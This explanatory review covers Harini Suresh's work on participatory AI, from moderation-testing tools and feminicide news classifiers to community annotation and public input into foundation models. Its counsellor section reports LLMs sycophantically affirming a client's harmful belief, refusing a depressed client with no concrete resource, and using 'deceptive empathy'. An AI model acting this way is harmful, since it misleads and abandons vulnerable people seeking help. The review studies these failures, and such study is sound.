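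They treat what people need as a separate question, with three levels. The top level has two long-term goals, understanding the model and trusting it. The middle level has seven objectives: improving the model, complying with rules, deciding how to act on an output, justifying that action, finding out how one's data are used, learning about the subject, and contesting a decision. The bottom level has five tasks, such as judging whether one prediction is reliable or detecting discrimination. The same task can serve several objectives. For example, a developer might look for discrimination to fix the model, while a rejected applicant might look for it to appeal.

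To try out the scheme, the team coded 58 papers on explaining models, with at least two people reading each. Instrumental knowledge of machine learning appeared in 23 papers, but formal knowledge of the milieu, such as an ethicist might have, appeared in only four. The objectives of improving the model and justifying decisions each appeared in 21 papers, contesting a decision in seven, and finding out how one's data are used in six. The papers on the last two objectives mostly gave legal reasons for them and did not build anything to help people achieve them.

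The team chose the papers partly by following citations, so these counts give only a rough picture of the field in 2021. The scheme also covers only what people want for themselves, so it leaves out persuading users, which was an aim in some of the papers. It is mainly useful for prompting a designer to ask who has been left out. It does not establish that people with personal knowledge can find faults in a model, because showing that requires giving them a way to test one.

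### Tests written by Reddit users

In *Kaleidoscope* (2023), Suresh, Shanmugam, D'Amour and colleagues built a tool for this purpose. They tried it on content moderation, where models flag comments for removal. Each community has its own rules, and a joke in one Reddit forum may be an insult in another.

In the identification step, a user finds a few comments that illustrate a concept, such as attacks on immigrants. In the generalization step, the tool finds comments with similar meanings by averaging the embeddings of the chosen examples and retrieving the comments closest to that average. The user keeps the relevant ones and repeats the search, often discovering new terms. One participant who started with "liberal" came across "SJW", short for "social justice warrior", and searched for that next.

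In the last step, specification and testing, the user states how the model should behave. The simplest test checks whether the model flags the comments in a set. Other tests compare the model's average output on two sets, or on one set before and after a change to the wording. The comparison between sets uses real comments but can't isolate the cause of a difference, since one set may, for example, contain longer comments. Changing the wording isolates the cause but may produce sentences nobody would write.

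Ten Reddit users and three moderators tried the tool for about an hour each, mostly testing Detoxify, a popular moderation model. One participant found that Detoxify flagged 98% of a set of personal attacks but only 8% of comments about piracy, which he considered important to catch in a forum about films. He doubted that the model would suit that forum but thought it might suit another he moderated, where most removed comments were insults.

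Another participant added "Yes, I'm gay" to harmless comments. This raised the predicted probability that the comments should be removed by an average of 26 percentage points with Detoxify and 52 with a second model trained on tweets. A third participant added "thanks for reading" to coded white supremacist comments, which lowered Detoxify's probability by 21 points and left the second model's unchanged.

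One participant's results show why both kinds of comparison are useful. Detoxify's probabilities were about 25 points lower for a set of transphobic attacks than for a set of homophobic ones. Replacing "gay" with "trans" in the homophobic comments made no significant difference, but real attacks on trans people in that forum took other forms, and the model missed more of them.

This is good evidence that people without technical training can quickly find specific, serious faults. It is less clear whether they then make better decisions, because the study had no comparison group and did not measure this. One moderator was delighted that the model caught just under two thirds of comments accusing other users of making up stories, but that figure does not include how many acceptable comments the model would also flag. The results also depend on which examples a user collects, and some concepts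 are hard to find in the data. A participant looking for positive discussions of LGBT people in a humour forum kept getting hostile comments instead.

Developers of current language model applications face a similar problem. *Project Kaleidoscope* (2026), a separate system despite the similar name, generates test questions for imagined users and has people review individual claims in the answers. Teams use those reviews to check automated judges, so people still decide what counts as a good answer in their setting.

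### Language models as counsellors

Some failures are hard to see without professional training. Earlier studies had found that instructing language models to use established therapy techniques improved their clinical performance, at least in short, controlled evaluations. Iftikhar, Xiao and colleagues (2025) examined whether such models also met the ethical standards therapists must follow in *How LLM Counselors Violate Ethical Standards in Mental Health Practice*. Suresh was the last of its five authors.

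For 18 months, the lead author observed seven peer counsellors from an online support service. The counsellors wrote instructions for models from the GPT, Llama and Claude families to use cognitive behavioural therapy, which helps people question unhelpful thoughts. They tested these by playing the client in 110 sessions, and met weekly to discuss what went wrong. Separately, three licensed psychologists reviewed 27 simulated sessions, in which a model replied to clients' messages from published conversations with human counsellors. The team sorted the problems into 15 risks under five themes and compared them with professional codes such as the American Psychological Association's.

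Some problems were failures to adapt. Models gave generic advice, talked too much, and recommended personal independence to a client worried about her family. In one simulated session, a client believed her father wished she had never been born. A therapist would normally help her examine that belief, but the model treated it as fact and sympathized. In another, a client who had mentioned being rejected said they felt lonely and depressed. The model replied that it could not help and suggested talking to a professional or someone they trusted, without giving a crisis line or any other specific resource. One psychologist described this as further rejection.

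The psychologists could see that the sympathetic reply to the first client and the refusal were both harmful in context, though an ordinary rater might score the reply well and a simple test might count the refusal as safe. One peer counsellor said that the model made quite a few mistakes but that she was "knowledgeable enough to redirect it". Someone seeking help for the first time may not know enough to do that, which makes the client a poor safeguard against the model's errors, like the participants who accepted wrong advice about leopards.

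The 15 risks vary in how firmly they are established. Failing to respond properly to a suicidal client is plainly dangerous. "Deceptive empathy", which covers phrases such as "I understand", is a violation only if one accepts that a model has no self and that such phrases therefore mislead people. The evidence for gender bias is a peer counsellor's report that the system flagged messages about female abusers but not male ones, and the platform's filter could have caused this instead of the model.

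*New study* (2025), Brown University's announcement, states that chatbots "systematically violate" ethical standards. The paper supports this in that the problems recurred across models and instructions, but it does not report how often each one occurred. The simulated clients also could not react to the model, because their messages came from conversations with someone else. All three psychologists worked in one country, the service specialized in one kind of therapy, and the models are now several generations old. Newer models may handle a crisis better, but the study can't show whether they do.

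Iftikhar and colleagues doubt that better instructions or another benchmark would be enough. They suggest certification, regular audits and professional supervision for systems sold for mental health use. They also point to an Illinois measure that bars AI from making therapeutic decisions independently. Because their study relied on practitioners' judgements of what would harm patients, they call for future work to include patients themselves.

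## How much can the people affected shape an AI system?

The Reddit users and counsellors in Suresh's studies judged models that other people had already built. In an earlier project, activists who keep records of murdered women helped Suresh and her colleagues decide what to build, which data to use and how to judge the result.

Feminicide, or femicide, means the gender-related killing of women and girls. Latin American feminists introduced the term "feminicidio" to include the state's part in the killings, through negligence, omission or complicity. Official records are often missing or incomplete, as D'Ignazio, Cruxên and colleagues (2022) noted in a paper Suresh co-authored. Queen Mary University of London's *Data activism against feminicide* attributes this partly to laws that leave out killings in public places or of trans women, and partly to authorities misclassifying other deaths.

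Activists compile counterdata, the data communities collect because official records are missing or inadequate. They search the news for killings, copy the details into a spreadsheet one by one, and publish the results as reports, maps or databases. They use these records to support families, raise public awareness and press for policy changes. They spend much of their time reading distressing articles about other violent events that don't belong in the database.

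### A news filter for activists

The Data Against Feminicide project, which researchers at MIT run with two Latin American organizations, interviewed 31 monitoring groups and held design sessions with some of them. The tool they settled on finds articles, and activists record the cases themselves. Bhargava, Suresh and colleagues describe how it works in *News as Data for Activists*. Each group chooses search terms and news sources. A classifier scores each matching article from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to report a feminicide, and the system keeps those above a threshold, normally 0.75. Activists found it exhausting to read about one death many times, so the system groups articles that seem to describe the same killing before emailing the list.

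The researchers built the training data with two activist groups, Women Count USA (399 articles in English) and Feminicidio Uruguay (424 in Spanish). They used logistic regression, and Suresh reports accuracies of 84.8% for English and 81.6% for Spanish. In *Participatory Machine Learning Models in Feminicide News Alert Detection*, Dogan (2022) reports that the model correctly classified about 81% of 74 articles held back from training and identified 93% of the relevant ones.

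These figures are a poor guide to performance in daily use. The model made about 14 mistakes on the 74 articles, and because it missed so few relevant ones, at least nine of the mistakes must have been false alarms. At that rate, Women Count USA, whose search matched roughly 15,000 stories a day, would have received well over a thousand irrelevant articles daily. Only 0.94% of the stories, or about 140, got through. The test articles were probably harder to tell apart than ordinary news, and the live system may have used a stricter threshold. Finding out how many relevant stories the live system missed would require reading a sample of the other 99%.

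Seven groups tried the tool for eight weeks in spring 2021. Each week they rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed that the tool had made finding and recording cases easier or less taxing.

| What the group tracked | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Missing and murdered Indigenous women and girls | 2.55 |
| Black women killed in encounters with police | 2.75 |
| Feminicides of Black women | 2.83 |
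| All feminicides in a region (four groups) | 3.86 |

Dawn Wilcox of Women Count USA used the tool to find 38 cases in one week, from sources she had never seen. But an activist at the Sovereign Bodies Institute, which tracks Indigenous victims, spent more time than usual because the tool returned so many irrelevant articles to check. The group tracking all feminicides of Black women rated the tool below the midpoint of the scale but kept using it because about four in ten of its alerts were relevant.

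Dogan suggests several explanations, which call for different remedies. The training set may have included too few articles about Black and Indigenous women, which more data could fix. Journalists may also write about these victims differently. Bhargava and colleagues add that reports often leave out a victim's race or Indigenous identity and misgender trans people, so the text may lack information the classifier needs. A better classifier also would not help with deaths that no newspaper reported.

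*Towards Intersectional Feminist and Participatory ML* (Suresh, Movva and colleagues, 2022) describes what the team did next. Intersectional feminism grew out of Black feminist thought and holds that forms of oppression such as racism and sexism combine, so looking at each separately misses what happens to people who face both. The pilot showed this on a small scale, because its tool for finding cases of murdered women worked worst for the groups tracking Black and Indigenous women, even though activists had helped design it.

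The classifier worked for most users, but the team still built new models with the Sovereign Bodies Institute and the African American Policy Forum, which tracks police violence against Black women. The researchers took relevant articles from the organizations' databases and added examples of the kinds of irrelevant article that the model tended to confuse with relevant ones. They also reconsidered whom the word "feminicide" includes. For evaluation, *Towards Intersectional Feminist and Participatory ML* combines statistical tests with qualitative and participatory checks of whether the results are relevant to each group.

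For police killings, the team trained two classifiers. One learned from all the articles to recognize police violence. The other learned only from articles about police violence, and its job was to separate feminicides from the rest. In terms of probability, they estimate the two factors on the right:

$$P(\text{police feminicide}) = P(\text{police violence}) \times P(\text{feminicide} \mid \text{police violence})$$

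A single classifier would have had few examples of police killings of women to learn from. Bhargava and colleagues report that, in initial evaluations, the new models returned a much higher share of relevant articles than the general one.

By then 26 groups were using the system, but it ran on the researchers' servers and relied heavily on Media Cloud, an academic archive of online news. Media Cloud had serious problems in late 2021 and early 2022, and the system delivered nothing for more than three months. Activists had shaped the tool but still depended on others to keep it running. The project has since worked with five Brazilian human rights organizations and started a design process with a group in Kenya, according to its entry at Ars Electronica, an Austrian organization for art and technology.

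### Agreeing on labels

The news reports themselves often blame victims or excuse their killers. In *Reimagining Data Work*, Gao, Cruxên and colleagues (2026) asked whether technology could help journalists and activists change this. They began by building a dataset of articles labelled with good and bad reporting practices. Suresh was the last of the six authors.

In commercial annotation, a small team usually writes the categories and low-paid workers apply them separately. In this project, the researchers drafted a set of categories from existing reporting guidelines and asked participants to change it. Between December 2024 and October 2025, 79 people from 35 countries took part, all with some expertise in journalism or gender-related issues.

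Fifty of them attended the opening workshop, held online in English, Spanish and Portuguese. In small groups, they read and labelled one to three articles each, then compared their answers. They soon added to the task, wanting, for instance, to label photographs as well as text and to mark sentences whose grammar hides the killer.

It was difficult to create a single set of categories for everyone. The English draft gave "passionate outburst" as an example of sensational language, but the Spanish translation was "crimen pasional", a phrase that has long been used to excuse killings of women. Participants disagreed about whether an article should give the exact location of a crime. Guidelines also conflict on whether to print the victim's name. Some news organizations print it to honour her memory, but doing so would violate a taboo among Apache and some Aboriginal Australian peoples.

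The team held separate Spanish and English workshops, with 31 and 14 participants, rather than settling these disputes by majority vote. It grouped participants by country or region. It aimed for what Gao and colleagues call "tactical consensus", a practical agreement that participants negotiate for one context so that the data are consistent enough to build something with. Participants don't have to agree about everything or think the categories would be right elsewhere.

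This worked fairly well in Spanish, where most participants came from Latin America. One group discussed how reports of "machete blows" can mark people in the Caribbean as poor or backward in a way that reports of a shooting would not, and refined the category for language that treats people as outsiders. Members of the English group came from countries as far apart as Nepal and Kenya, and most spoke English as a second language. They usefully discussed terms such as "honour killing" and "dowry death" but found it much harder to turn them into shared categories. One participant from Egypt pointed out that the country's English-language coverage is usually more progressive than its Arabic coverage, so a dataset in English would misrepresent its press.

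Participants in both workshops shared feminist commitments. Tactical consensus would be harder to reach between, say, police officers and the people they stop, and a minority could end up agreeing to categories that suit everyone else. Gao and colleagues raise this problem and suggest that datasets could record disagreements instead of resolving them.

Even here, participants had no say in their pay. The researchers set it without consulting them, reasoning that budgets and university rules left little to discuss. Participants received $60 for the second round, or $100 if they also led a group. Twenty-eight people then labelled articles at home for $40, plus a bonus of $50 to $150 if they labelled five or more. Someone who labelled one article therefore earned $40, while someone who labelled 60 earned at most $190, or just over $3 per article. The researchers chose this structure to avoid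 rewarding volume alone, but it shows how hard it is to pay fairly for such work.

The workshops also left open whether to build an AI tool at all. Participants thought of many possible tools and worried these tools would make stories more alike or introduce false information. One participant hoped that producing the data would teach people enough about reporting to make a tool unnecessary.

### The participatory ceiling

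Both feminicide projects had a specific subject and a community that cared about it. A foundation model, which a developer trains on broad data so that others can adapt it to many tasks, has neither. *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models* (Suresh, Tseng and colleagues, 2024) examined how much power the public then had over such models.

They rated existing methods on a scale by Fernando Delgado and co-authors, which runs from consultation (asking people's preferences) through inclusion (discussing particular design choices) and collaboration (designing together) to ownership (participants shape the whole process). The rating covers the goal of participation, who takes part, what form it takes, and the stakes, meaning what participants can change.

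| Method | What participants do | Level of power |
|---|---|---|
| Training on human feedback | Choose the better of two model outputs | Consultation |
| Public rule-making | Propose, discuss or vote on principles | Inclusion in goal and choice of participants, consultation in form and stakes |
| Red teaming | Try to make a model misbehave | Between consultation and inclusion |
| Work with one group or field | Identify risks, write guidelines or tests | Mostly inclusion |

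When a developer trains a model on human feedback, contractors' choices between outputs are used to train a second model to predict which outputs people prefer. The developer then uses the second model's scores to adjust the first. The contractors can't say that the question was a bad one. Red teamers know more than the contractors and sometimes discuss their findings with the developer, but the developer decides what to do about those findings.

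The AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI have both supported public rule-making for AI, but participants could not decide what data a model would learn from, what it would be for, or whether to release it. In Collective Constitutional AI, Anthropic asked a representative sample of about 1,000 American adults to vote on principles for a language model or submit their own, then used the result in training. OpenAI funded several projects that collected public views, though many gave no explicit guidance on how to use what they found.

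Suresh and colleagues argue that communities face a "participatory ceiling", a limit on how far they can shape a model meant for almost every use. One of the two causes they give is that a few companies control the models and have little reason to share that control. These companies answer to shareholders, deny liability for what others do with their products, and may fear that a community board would criticize them in public.

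The other cause is that the model is meant to be universal, which would still be true if a government or an open-source group built it. People know most about their own circumstances, but developers of a universal model ask them questions that aren't about anyone's particular circumstances. A high-school teacher might have to decide whether it matters more for a model to be respectful or to convey clear intentions, but could say far more about the risks of putting an AI tutor in a particular classroom.

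Suresh and colleagues chose examples to illustrate the range of existing methods. These show that developers had given participants little power by early 2024, but they can't show that this limit is inherent. A law might require a company to accept the outcome of a public vote, for example. The argument from universality explains why people's input is vague better than it explains why that input has no force, since voters in a national election also choose between broad programmes, and their choice is binding.

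There is also a good case for public input into the base model. Someone who asks a general chatbot about a symptom at home gets whatever behaviour the developer chose, with no clinic or patient group in between, so only input at that level reaches them. Suresh and colleagues do not oppose such input, but say it is not enough by itself. Collective Constitutional AI supports both views. Anthropic used the public's principles in training, but kept those with wide agreement and dropped contested ones, such as whether a model should put individual or collective good first, even though a developer has least authority to decide those questions alone.

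### Three layers

Suresh and colleagues propose adding two layers above the general base model, which they call the foundation. The first, the subfloor, holds data, adapted models, tests and rules for one field, such as health care, and ideally belongs to non-profits, unions, local governments or community groups. The second, the surface, is a particular use in a particular place. All their examples are hypothetical, although they discussed each one with an expert in the field.

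The clearest example is software that transcribes a medical appointment and drafts the clinical note. It has to handle many accents and dialects without making medical errors or repeating stereotypes. The developer of a general model knows too little about any one group of patients, and a single clinic may not have enough recordings of a less common dialect.

At the subfloor layer, patient organizations would pool their resources. One organization in a mainly Black community might collect recordings of African American Language and work with Black midwives to identify risks in maternal care. Another might record the accents and idioms of an Asian American immigrant community and name mental health as its main concern. Together they would adapt a shared speech model and test it for both sets of risks.

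At the surface, staff and patients at a hospital would use those results to decide whether to accept or refuse the software. If they accepted it, they would test it on the hospital's own patients and set up ways for people to opt out or correct a note before it entered the record. The hospital would not have to repeat the work on dialects, and it would have evidence about the system that did not come from the company selling it.

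In the journalism example, publishers and writers would pool their copyright claims, perhaps through a union, and demand payment from model developers, which few of them could afford to do alone. The finance example gives people less power. Cardholders would report unfairly declined payments, and working groups would turn the reports into guidance for banks. The banks would still decide whether to follow it, so this is close to consultation on the paper's own scale. Moving participation to a narrower field makes it more concrete, but people gain power only if they also own something or can withhold it.

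The feminicide projects offer a partial test, since the news filter resembles a small subfloor that serves many groups. Sharing it saved work, but the shared classifier failed the groups with the least common needs until the researchers built separate ones. A speech model that pools many dialects could fail in the same way. The annotation workshops suggest that the patient organizations would also struggle to agree on common standards, and that months of meetings would need funding. Suresh and colleagues themselves warn that a subfloor with too broad a remit could become another centre of power, and that spreading responsibility over three layers makes it harder to say who is liable when a patient is harmed.

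*Can Data Work be Reparative?* (Chandhiramowuli, Wang and Taylor, 2026) studies Tattle Civic Tech, an organization in India that already does something like this. Tattle brought together 23 people, including social workers, journalists and psychologists, for six online workshops. The participants wrote prompts in Hindi to test whether language models respond safely to requests involving hate or sex-related crimes. Translating English prompts would have missed much of what they knew about caste, religion and gender.

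The contributors had real influence over the content and helped choose sex-related crimes as a topic. But the prompts were for a benchmark run by ML Commons, an industry and academic consortium that funded the work and had its own list of 12 hazards. Tattle also had not settled how much such experts should earn, what rights they should have over the dataset, or who should make later decisions about it. The lead author helped Tattle with these questions, so this is an insider's account, which makes the difficulties it reports more credible.

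### Speculative risks and AI governance

In the 2024 paper, Suresh and colleagues also write that there is "tremendous hype" about artificial general intelligence, and that governing foundation models requires people to speculate about risks that may be remote from their lives. They cite a warning by Christina Harrington and co-authors that open-ended exercises in imagining technology can frustrate marginalized communities. Suresh and colleagues would rather ask people about harms they are experiencing now, which demands less of them and makes better use of what they know. This advice does not address how likely or serious the more distant risks are.

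Suresh has since helped to organize a workshop on AI governance, known as STAIG. *Sociotechnical AI Governance* (Feng, Pang and colleagues, 2025) lists her and Emily Tseng, her co-author on the participation paper, among the nine organizers. The workshop took place in Yokohama and online on 27 April 2025, according to Microsoft's conference schedule, as part of CHI, a large conference on how people use computers. Its own description calls it the first CHI workshop on the subject.

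According to its call for papers, the effects of AI always depend on both what the technology can do and social conditions, such as who holds power in an organization. The call therefore invited papers from lawyers and public officials as well as academics and people in industry. One of the resulting papers, by Mehrotra, De Winkel and colleagues (2025) in *The Sociotechnical Turn in AI Governance*, compares how researchers use the word "sociotechnical" and where their approaches differ, in the hope that a clearer theory will help the people who write the rules.
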